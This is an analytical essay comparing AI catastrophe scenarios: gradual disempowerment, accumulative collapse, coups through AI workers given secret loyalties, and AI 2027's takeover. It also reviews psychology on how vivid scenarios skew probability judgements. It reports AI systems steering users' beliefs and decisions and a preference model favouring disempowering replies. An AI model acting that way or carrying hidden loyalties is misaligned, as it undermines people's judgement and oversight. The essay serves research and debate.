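Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to function. A customer can reliably buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and she has money to spend because somebody needs her work too. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook how much this need protects them, because nobody has ever lived without it.

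Now suppose AI becomes the cheaper or better choice for most work:

- Firms that keep people overseeing every decision lose business to firms that don't.
- Workers receive a smaller share of income, so what they want has less effect on what the economy produces.
- Employers and students stop investing in skills that they expect machines to have soon, which speeds up the replacement.
- Governments that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to make sure that citizens are represented.
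- Companies spend their growing wealth on influencing law and public opinion, which clears the way for more replacement.

Eventually people can no longer command resources, affect what happens or reverse their loss of power. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may stay rich through shares, government payments or a basic income but have almost no say in what happens. In the absolute version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs, even though the economy is wealthy.

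This path does not require a sudden jump in ability, a single dominant system or an AI that seeks power, so most objections to near certainty about takeover don't apply to it. Aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. But the path has its own shared assumption, that people who resist the pressure to replace humans will lose to people who give in.

Later work has mostly elaborated the idea. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws it as a flowchart from capable AI, through lost jobs, to people who cannot afford to live. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds a political mechanism in which selective public outrage makes human deliberation look inefficient, so governments delegate more to AI. People then lose the ability to judge what the AI does,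 and eventually to contest it. The paper calls this the primary mechanism of disempowerment, but a plausible chain of steps can't show that it matters more than wages or taxes.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lacking any realistic means of getting it back. On this definition, a society could depend heavily on AI without being permanently disempowered. The second condition is much harder to observe than the first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even for military AI, disempowerment still needs a formal framework to define it clearly, and that the loss of control may be too subtle to detect before people have ceded their authority.

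#### What 1.5 million conversations show

The most direct measurement so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), concerns individuals. The study used an automated tool that protects users' privacy to rate 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. It looked for conversations that could lead a user to believe something false, hand a moral judgement over to the AI, or let the AI make a decision that ought to express the user's own values. Losing a skill did not count by itself, so someone who can't navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered under the study's definition.

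Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. Rates were higher when people asked about relationships, lifestyle or health. In one pattern, users had the AI write their romantic messages across 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending. Some users later regretted messages the AI had drafted and said things like "it wasn't me".

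Two further findings bear more directly on Kulveit and colleagues' argument. First, users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. Developers often train chatbots on such ratings, so the market may reward an AI for taking over people's judgement. Second, the share of moderate or severe cases in user feedback rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. The people who send feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

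This study is good evidence that one mechanism exists, but weak evidence about where society is going. It mainly measured the potential for harm, since researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person did next. Someone can also let a chatbot make their romantic decisions while voters and workers keep all their influence over governments and firms. Sharma and colleagues suggest how the personal and societal effects could connect, though they did not test this. In their account, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the people in those teams have stopped using their own judgement, more of the world's important work will reflect values that nobody holds. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

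*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) raises a similar worry on theoretical grounds. An AI that can only give advice gains power over events as fast as its user stops second-guessing it, and the advice itself affects how fast that happens. A test before launch could show that no single answer does much harm and still miss the danger, because the user's trust keeps growing after launch.

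### Collapse from many smaller harms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, catastrophe caused by one abrupt event, from accumulative risk, catastrophe caused by many smaller harms that wear down society's resilience. The takeover scenario is the usual example of decisive risk. Writers on AI ethics already study the smaller harms, such as disinformation, surveillance, fraud and lost jobs, but most people treat them as a separate subject from human extinction.

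Her causal steps come from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. AI causes a problem in one place, and connections carry it to others, as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. The problems then amplify one another. For instance, if governments watch citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Each round leaves society less able to correct itself, until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed.

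Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and new jobs have not replaced them. Fake material is so widespread that rational public debate is almost impossible. The world economy has split into rival blocs led by the United States and China. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and people who no longer trust any source of news turn on one another. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and they drift into war.

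Writers often group this path with gradual disempowerment because both are slow, but the condition of society along the way would differ.

| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | one misaligned superintelligence | many AI systems that each do local damage | firms and states that choose AI over people |
| How it spreads | rapidly, through almost everything connected to the system | through clusters such as finance or the news, which then affect one another | through competition, and through wealth that buys political influence |
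| Condition of the economy shortly before the end | possibly normal | fragile and unstable | possibly booming |
| How it ends | seizure of control | a shock, then collapse | no particular event |

Evidence for accumulative risk could therefore be evidence against gradual disempowerment. A run of AI-related crashes and blackouts would support Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, but would also give firms a reason to replace people more slowly. Rapid growth with few accidents would better fit the account of gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues.

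Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived and recovered from past collapses of civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of Covid-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The example shows how quickly trouble can spread, but not that recovery would be impossible, and the world economy did recover from the pandemic. Her reply would be stronger if she identified something that would permanently prevent people from rebuilding.

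Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity an advantage of the model because it directs attention to thresholds and early warning signs. But she leaves setting those thresholds to other work, and says researchers still need to model the feedback and check their models against history and experiments. Her hypothesis is about what happens when harms combine, but much of the evidence she cites shows that individual kinds of harm are real. For example, she notes that the governments of Greece and Poland used spyware against opponents, and that a company investigated whether drug-discovery software could design toxic compounds.

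### What might slow or redirect these paths

Both slow paths depend on feedback that makes matters worse. Social processes often also provoke feedback that counteracts them, and Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh leave this out. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, welcomes their attention to the economy and politics, but he thinks they still treat technology as the main cause of events and the public as passive.

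Jedlička says that people interpret what is happening to them and then organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In recent years, opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage it by poisoning its training data, and American screenwriters bargained for rules on its use in 2023. Jedlička expects societies to divide between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost theirs to it, with serious conflict between them. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union, China and the United States have such different laws and institutions that AI will probably spread through them at different speeds and with different results.

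Jedlička is surely right that a smooth slide is unlikely, but it is less clear whether resistance would change the outcome. The machine-breakers lost, and he acknowledges that their direct effect was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also have a reason to expect workers to do worse this time, because a strike has no force when the employer can run the business without the strikers. The outcome may therefore depend on whether workers act while firms still need them. Many of those whom AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were and could win protections in that time. Differences between countries would help only if a country that limits AI can avoid falling far behind one that doesn't.

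Jedlička adds a path he calls the social singularity. The expectation of very advanced AI could cause an upheaval before any such AI exists, as people fight over what they think is coming. This is perhaps the least developed idea in the debate, but it is one of the few that could be tested soon, since expectations already affect polls and protests.

This kind of friction is central to the "normal technology" view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread and change society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. On this path, after a new ability appears in the laboratory, firms still have to find a use for it, reorganise their work around it and satisfy customers and regulators. Each step gives people time to notice problems and correct them.

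History gives the view some support. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, through electrification and the arrival of the computer. But they argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move up to harder ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know what to calculate, and AI can increasingly do both. A firm can also copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, without owing it a minimum wage or social security contributions. AI may therefore face fewer of the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies.

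The two sides make different predictions about that 60%. If it stays steady while AI becomes able to do most office work, the normal technology view will look very strong. If it falls for years, the gradual disempowerment view will look very strong. A steady figure today does little to decide between them, because Kulveit and colleagues expect the fall to come later. The two views are also partly compatible, since Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about speed and people could still lose their influence, over fifty years instead of five.

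### Few owners or many

Another path leaves a very small number of humans in charge. Even a dictator today relies on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do their jobs and obeyed one person, nobody would be in a position to refuse. The head of an AI company or a government might openly command such a workforce. Or somebody inside an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty and have them build the same loyalty into their successors, until armies and ministries in several countries relied on these systems. A small group might also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup.

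This path doesn't require misaligned AI, and people have seized power many times before, so it is easier to believe than some of the others. Two things weaken it as an alternative to the takeover scenario. First, the plotter must trust an AI capable of overthrowing a state to hand him power afterward. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the coup becomes an AI takeover that he helped bring about, though if alignment is easy, the danger from human plotters grows. Second, a coup in one country is not a catastrophe for humanity unless that country's lead in AI is large enough to dominate the rest.

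Kulveit and colleagues share the worry about concentrated power but think the debate should also consider power passing from people to AI systems altogether. They argue that even the systems' owners may lose effective control, because AI will do too much work too quickly for anyone to oversee. The industry's current structure makes concentration at least possible. Jedlička notes that a handful of corporations, backed by banks, investors and government agencies, control the leading research.

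Goertzel recommends decentralised development, which his own platform offers. He argues that the doom scenarios typically assume one actor builds AGI. He thinks AGI would be much less likely to have a narrow and destructive goal if thousands or millions of people with different interests contributed to it and governed it. He compares this with open-source software, which is often safer than closed software. He fears that campaigns against AGI will push development underground or lead to regulations that hand control to a small elite.

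The comparison with software holds only in part. Open code is often safe because many people can find and fix a fault before it does much harm. That helps with honest mistakes but doesn't stop a user who wants to cause harm and has the same tools as everyone else. In Kasirzadeh's story of 2040, for example, AI becomes widely available, and small private laboratories with little expertise use it to develop deadlier pathogens. Contributors might also all copy the same flawed training method, and their diversity would then offer no protection.

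Goertzel is encouraged that developers can influence language models' behaviour through training, which suggests to him that machines can learn values. Sharma and colleagues' findings are less encouraging. They examined a preference model, a system that scores answers during training, whose developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to disempower the user, so the training had worked but had not reliably favoured what was good for people.

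Recent model releases have not tested Goertzel's proposal. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek have widened access by releasing models that anyone can download and modify, but the public did not help decide how to build them. Shared decision-making is the part of the proposal that is supposed to make AGI safer.

### Little studied, or only less famous

Most proponents of these paths say that the field has neglected them. Kulveit and colleagues write that deliberate misuse and abrupt takeover "have motivated most of the work on AI existential risk". Kasirzadeh says that conventional discussion often neglects accumulation. She grants, though, that a growing number of scholars look beyond decisive events, and she names four works that do. Drexler says that safety research has often focused on rational agents with no particular internal structure. They all know the field well and may be right,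 but none supports the claim with figures on papers, researchers or funding.

Soares also complains of neglect, but of part of the takeover problem. His 2022 post, which contains his reply to Drexler, tries to explain why hardly anyone is working on what he considers the hard part of that problem. The first nine proposals he discusses are a rough sample of what safety researchers were then thinking about. Eight concern ways to make a powerful general AI honest, aligned or easier to understand, and only Drexler's tries to avoid building such a system. That fits the critics' description of the field, but Soares chose the proposals for their bearing on his own problem. Someone surveying work on jobs, surveillance or democracy would have found very different people.

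So a field can concentrate on one kind of AI and still, according to someone who fears that kind, neglect the question that matters. Critics could be right both that the field is too narrow and that it neglects this question, but moving the same researchers can't fix both problems.

Unequal attention might also be sensible. Ngo accepts that superintelligent services are much less likely than superintelligent agents to cause an existential catastrophe, and he uses this as a reason to study agents. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, whereas cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes only four and a half. Ngo says he is less sure of this argument than of his others. It depends on the sizes of the risks, which the two sides dispute. It also leaves out how much each extra researcher can still achieve, and the first person to work on a subject may well discover more than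 the hundredth.

AI services are the clearest case of a path that is less famous but has been studied. Alexander had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, and by 2019 Drexler's ideas seemed like common sense to him. This worried him, because he had thought of none of them himself. When he asked his readers whether anyone had discussed these ideas before, many pointed to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued for a world of many AIs, and to a debate about "tool AI". One commenter traced that debate back to at least 2012 and listed Yudkowsky among the people who had written about it. Leading figures had heard the idea and argued against it at length, though not necessarily well.

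Gradual disempowerment has quickly gained attention. Within two years of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, the subject had a definition, a flowchart, a proposed political mechanism, a study at a leading AI company, and a critic, Jedlička, who treated it as a whole class of scenarios. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving helped fund the work on advice. These examples don't show what share of the field's effort the subject gets, but it is no longer ignored. It still lacks measurement, because almost all of this work is conceptual and the large study of real conversations measures how chatbots influence individuals rather than humanity's influence over its institutions.

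Kasirzadeh cites a large literature on the individual harms that contribute to accumulative risk, including disinformation, surveillance, discrimination and lost jobs. Research has hardly started on how these harms interact and whether they could cause an unrecoverable collapse, and the simulations she calls for are the obvious place to begin. The general worry about concentration of power is also familiar, and Kulveit and colleagues observe that the existing debate on the economics of AI often focuses on it. The particular case of a coup that relies on AI workers and soldiers is newer.

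Much of what seems neglected to people in AI safety is studied in other disciplines. Historians of technology have long studied how inventions spread and how people resist them, and Jedlička complains that writers of AI scenarios make too little use of this research. The normal technology view draws on the same kind of evidence, which is not scarce even though few people who write about superintelligence cite it.

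The least studied futures seem to be those in which things go well, or go badly in some places and recover in others. Goertzel's claim that shared control makes AGI safer rests on little more than an analogy. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Jedlička explains why resistance is likely but does not estimate how often it would succeed. Researchers could start studying that now by comparing industries or countries in which workers won limits on AI with similar ones in which they did not.

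## How a detailed scenario changes a reader's judgement

A future that nobody has described in detail is at a disadvantage with ordinary readers as well as researchers. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people tend to judge an outcome more probable once they can picture it, and that they give too little weight to possibilities nobody has described. Most of the experiments concern cars, elections and causes of death, so they show how an AI takeover scenario might mislead readers but don't measure how much it does.

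### What a list leaves out

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) examines diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. Engineers use these diagrams to estimate risks they have little direct experience of, such as radioactive waste escaping from a salt mine. The study used a more familiar problem, a car that won't start. A later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), repeats the design and figures.

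Students imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays belonged to each branch of a diagram of possible causes. The full diagram had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two more groups of students saw diagrams with three of the named branches missing. Every group was told that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

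Students with the full diagram put 7.8 delays under "all other problems" and 39 under the starting system, ignition and mischief. Students who never saw those three branches should therefore have put about 47 delays under "all other problems". They put 14 there and gave most of the rest to the battery and the fuel system, which were on their diagram. The psychologists repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

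| Who saw a shortened diagram | People | Delays that belonged under "all other problems" | Delays they put there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first version | 29 | 46.8 | 14.0 |
| Students, second version | 26 | 61.1 | 22.7 |
| Mechanics, first version | 16 | 44.1 | 21.5 |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That is a little harsh, since the mechanics allowed for about 41% of the delays missing from the diagram, and students with the same diagram allowed for only 16%. The groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, even professional mechanics allowed for less than half of what the diagram left out.

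This may happen because people fail to think of the missing causes, are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?* They concluded that failing to think of causes is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that uncertainty about the branches can add to it.

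Someone whose first serious reading about AI is a takeover scenario is like a mechanic given a diagram with one large branch and a small box for everything else. For this reader, the box contains AI services, gradual disempowerment and slow, ordinary progress. The comparison is imperfect because a mechanic could check his estimates against repair records, and nobody has such records for the future of AI. The experiment therefore gives a reason to expect that the reader will underestimate the likelihood of these other futures, but no way to work out how likely they are.

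### Details that make a story more believable

A scenario names one possibility and adds causes, motives and dates. Each of these details can make the story more convincing while making it less probable.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the best-known experiments on how detail affects judgements of probability in 1983. They described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second answer, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging a combination more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

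Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on professional forecasters is closer to the AI debate. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding the invasion made the forecast harder to fulfil, but it also gave the forecasters a reason why relations might break down, and the second group's estimate was more than three times as high.

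Yudkowsky retells this experiment in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*. In a companion essay, *Burdensome Details*, he urges readers to require separate support for each added detail. So he has long understood the danger of a persuasive story, and he and Soares attach a similar warning to the virus story in their book. The warning is honest, but it may not protect readers much. The students in the car experiment also knew that their diagram was incomplete, and they still allowed far too little for what was missing.

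The forecasters' answers can be defended. The two groups answered different questions, and the people who read about Poland learned of a possible cause that the others may not have considered. They could reasonably raise their estimate, in which case the other group's mistake was to overlook that cause. A takeover scenario can also inform a reader by describing a route to catastrophe that she had overlooked. But whatever she learns from it should raise her estimate of takeover in general at least as high as her estimate of that particular story. She should also expect that she would have learned something from equally good stories about other futures that she hasn't read.

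The fallacy is much less common in some conditions than in others. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that significantly fewer people made the error on the Linda problem when they had a mild incentive to answer correctly. The proportion fell sharply when people could consult one another, especially in groups of three rather than two. The paper concludes that there are serious doubts about how much the error matters in real economic decisions. Tversky and Kahneman had already reduced the error by changing the question. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100 fell into each group, only 25% did. The rate dropped to 11% among students who first had to estimate how many of the 100 were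 over 55.

These remedies work by making it obvious that one group contains the other. Someone reading a scenario alone doesn't get this help, and neither did the forecasters in Istanbul, who each saw only one version. The failed demonstrations are reassuring about people who discuss a scenario together and put numbers on its parts, but less so about a reader who finishes a gripping story and notices how likely it feels.

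### Outcomes that are easy or hard to imagine

Imagining an outcome can make people judge it more likely, even without new information. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) that people then thought the victory they had imagined more likely. Explaining an outcome has a similar effect. In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (1977), Ross, Lepper and colleagues had participants read a real patient's case history and explain why some later event, such as suicide, might have followed. The participants then rated that event as more likely, even when they knew from the start that it was hypothetical.

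But imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students whose version had familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it. Students who had to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, found this difficult and thought they were less likely to catch it. Gradual disempowerment has no particular event at the end for a reader to picture, so publicising it by asking people to imagine a slow loss of influence might leave them less worried than before.

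All this fits what psychologists call availability, a rule of thumb in which people judge how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Slovic and colleagues describe a study that compared two American newspapers' coverage of 41 causes of death with people's estimates of how many each one killed. Disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, yet the papers carried about three times as many articles on homicide. People's estimates followed the coverage closely, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 for the two papers after allowing for the true number of deaths. It is uncertain whether the coverage shaped the estimates, because editors may also print what their readers already fear.

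They also give an example from the 1970s of scientists who came to regret a warning. Leading researchers on recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms, publicly warned of a remote risk that new organisms could escape and contaminate people. At first they won praise for their sense of responsibility. Then speculation grew, the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and people often forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. The critics of takeover scenarios fear something like this. One anecdote can't show how often it happens, and a reaction can be overheated even when the original warning was sound.

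Defenders of the takeover scenario can also draw one of their better arguments from availability. The geographer Robert Kates found in 1962 that people living on flood plains seemed unable to conceive of floods that had never occurred, and treated the worst recent flood as roughly the worst possible. Sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then fall as memories fade. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so people who rely on experience will probably underestimate its probability, and a vivid scenario may correct the mistake. The critics' worry is less convincing for the public as a whole than for people who have read a great deal about one scenario and little about others.

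### Support theory

Tversky later worked with another psychologist, Derek Koehler, on a theory that accounts for many of these results. In *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description evokes a certain amount of support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence and examples that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

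P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for the two descriptions.

The central assumption is about what Brenner and Koehler call "unpacking", or replacing a general description with a list of its parts. "Death from an accident" covers the same deaths as "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but people usually find more support for the longer version. Unpacking A therefore raises the judged probability of A rather than B, and unpacking B lowers it.

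Suppose that, for a hypothetical reader, takeover and "everything else" each have a support of 3. She gives takeover a probability of 3/6, or 50%. If four named paths with a support of 2 each replace "everything else", their total is 8, and her probability of takeover falls to 3/11, or 27%. Dividing takeover into three forms, such as a pandemic, hacked weapons and mass manipulation, with a support of 2 each, would instead raise her probability of takeover.

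| | Against "everything else" | Against four named paths |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover as a single item | 50% | 27% |
| Takeover in three named forms | 67% | 43% |

The four cases differ only in how the events are described, yet the reader's estimate ranges from about a quarter to two thirds.

The theory also predicts that when people judge more than two possibilities separately, their probabilities will add up to more than 100%. With only two possibilities, the total is about 100%. Suppose the same reader judges takeover and each of the four other paths one at a time, always against an unnamed remainder with a support of 3. She gives takeover 3/6, or 50%, and each of the others 2/5, or 40%, for a total of 210%. If only one of the five futures can happen, the total should not exceed 100%. Tversky and Koehler found this excess in experiments, and it was larger when people judged probabilities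 than when they judged frequencies. Anyone who collects estimates of AI catastrophe from specialists in different kinds of catastrophe should probably check whether the estimates could all be true together.

This doesn't make 27% a better estimate than 50%. Support theory describes how people judge probabilities, and a long list of weak alternatives could lead someone to dismiss a well-founded fear. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) also found, in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, that unpacking a group into untypical examples could lower its judged probability instead of raising it. A critic who answers a takeover scenario with several far-fetched futures might therefore make takeover look more likely.

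In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), the psychologists Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that people who had explained one outcome became less biased towards it if they then explained another. The second outcome had to be plausible, but it did not have to be the opposite of the first. This suggests that readers of an AI scenario could reduce their bias towards it by working through a second plausible story in the same detail before deciding how likely the first one is.

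### Very high confidence

Yudkowsky's 99.5% equals odds of 199 to 1, and experiments on confidence give a reason to be wary of such odds from anyone. Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give on their answer. People who gave odds of 100 to 1 should have been right about 99% of the time, but they were right only 73% of the time. At odds of a million to one, they were still wrong one time in ten. In a second experiment, people first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds. They gave extreme odds less often, but only 83% of their answers at 50 to 1 or more were correct.

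Slovic and colleagues think a key reason is that people don't notice how much their knowledge depends on shaky assumptions. For example, 30% of the people in the first experiment wrongly gave odds above 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide. Murders come to mind more easily than suicides, and these people had apparently treated that as strong evidence.

Experts can make the same mistake when they have to go beyond their data. Seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, and each gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the actual height. None of the ranges contained it.

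These results are a reason not to treat anyone's feeling of certainty as strong evidence, including LeCun's confidence that AI is less dangerous than an asteroid. They can't show that Yudkowsky is wrong, because he has thought about his question for decades, whereas the people in the experiments answered a long series of questions, some of them misleading, in one sitting.

### What scholars say about vivid AI stories

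Researchers have also asked whether vivid stories about AI distort the public's view of it. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars of AI and related subjects in the summer of 2020, drawn from computing, social science, literature and other fields. The scholars described a debate split between AI as a threat and AI as a cure for everything. One said that the books of Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom contain "wonderful stories" about how AGI might go wrong. The interviewee said these stories made the subject very easy to talk about, but that didn't mean it was the greatest risk.

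Another interviewee explained that some stories about AI never get told because much of the good it does consists of slight improvements in factories, farms, postal systems and supply chains, where storytellers seldom spend time. The same applies to most slow, undramatic futures, including the one Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They lack the ready-made plot of a machine that turns on its makers, because they consist of changes such as a firm taking years to reorganise its accounts department.

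The interviews are evidence of what these scholars believe. Chubb and colleagues say they did not study the stories themselves, and they did not measure the effect on the public. People who warn that vivid stories mislead the public can also underrate a future because it sounds like a story, and some of the scholars' judgements have aged badly. One thought human-level AI was more a matter for science fiction than a realistic expectation. Another said that no existing system could do anything like what most humans can do, which was fairly safe to claim in 2020 but is much harder to defend now that AI systems write working software.

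### "AI 2027"

The best-known detailed scenario about AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, leads the group, and Scott Alexander helped write the scenario. It describes, mostly month by month, how a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own AI research until it has systems that are far beyond human ability and that its staff cannot trust. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and its AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and makes its AI safe, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

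AI 2027 is less certain than its title suggests. It calls its scenario a best guess, but it also describes predicting such events as an impossible task and says that its uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. A note added in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings explains that 2027 had been its authors' modal (most likely) year for the arrival of AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode and the median can differ a great deal. A year with only a 15% chance can be the most likely one if every other year has less, and a reader who remembers the title will probably think the chance was much higher.

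They wrote one concrete story anyway, partly because they thought hardly anyone had described a plausible path to superintelligence in detail. They worked forward from the present by repeatedly asking what would happen next. This method can expose gaps that are easy to miss in a general argument, because the writer has to decide what the government does in a particular month and whether the company's computers could do the work. They wrote the racing ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. But both endings depend on the same very rapid progress, so a future in which AI improves slowly is still grouped with everything else.

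The authors seem to have understood this problem, since they invited readers to argue with the scenario and promised prizes for the best alternatives. They received substantial replies. In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that the hostile AI's technology keeps improving in the story while everyone else's defences hardly do. He accepted much of the story but changed an important step, so his criticism is useful but isn't a complete rival scenario. The normal technology view, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in the same month as *AI 2027*, is a much fuller alternative, but it is an argument with no characters or month-by-month plot. If the experiments on imagination are any guide, that alone puts it at a disadvantage with readers.

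The group has also checked its own predictions. In early 2026 it estimated that, on the things it could measure, AI had progressed in 2025 at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and it judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on schedule. If everything continued at that pace, events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. This is a good record for such specific forecasts, and few critics have offered any that are as easy to check. But the predictions whose dates have passed concern products, spending and test scores. They provide very little evidence about whether a superintelligence would turn on people, although a reader who sees the early predictions come roughly true may well find the ending more believable.

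Hoes and Gilardi used news headlines in their experiments on AI fears, and headlines lack the chain of causes that makes a scenario persuasive. Researchers could test the complaint directly by giving one group *AI 2027*, a second group an equally detailed story of slow change, and a third group both. Support theory predicts that people who read both stories would give takeover a lower probability than people who read only *AI 2027*. If those two groups gave similar answers, critics would have much less reason to blame the scenario for readers' confidence.

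## Whether fear of extinction takes attention from other risks

A takeover scenario may make readers more afraid of AI without making them worry less about anything else. The distraction hypothesis implies that they will worry less about AI's present harms, or that newspapers, funders and legislators will neglect those harms. For some time, people asserted or denied this without checking. The evidence now goes against the hypothesis on public opinion, but there is much less evidence on news coverage, funding and legislation.

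### The complaint and Price's reply

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next month a *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" called stories about existential risk fearmongering and contrasted them with serious discussion of "actual risks".

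Hanna and Bender (2024), in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, list some of those actual risks, such as wrongful arrests, wider surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. The subtitle of the online version, Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, adds that good regulation needs science that investigates real harms, not "glorified press releases about existential risks". Bender still holds this view. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she accuses AI companies of telling people to "look over here" and ignore environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

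These articles give good evidence that the harms are real, but not that they would get more attention if nobody talked about extinction. Critics who claim this need to explain how one subject takes attention from the other, and Blake Richards and three co-authors offered an explanation in July 2023. They wrote that people and institutions have limited attention and that people take cues from one another about what to attend to, so public discussion gathers around a few subjects. This is plausible, but it implies only that something loses attention when extinction gains it. That could be algorithmic bias, or it could be a subject unrelated to AI, such as tax policy.

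The philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied to the *Nature* editorial in *Big bang, low bar*. He argues from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that seals in its booster rockets could fail in cold weather, managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers at the agency thought it was about one in 100. For AI, Price takes the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept. The median estimate of 5% in the survey of AI researchers is 500,000 times that limit.

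Price also asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. Regulators will have to deal with both, and decisions about today's AI may limit the choices available later. He accepts that time and money are finite but thinks this favours studying the risks together.

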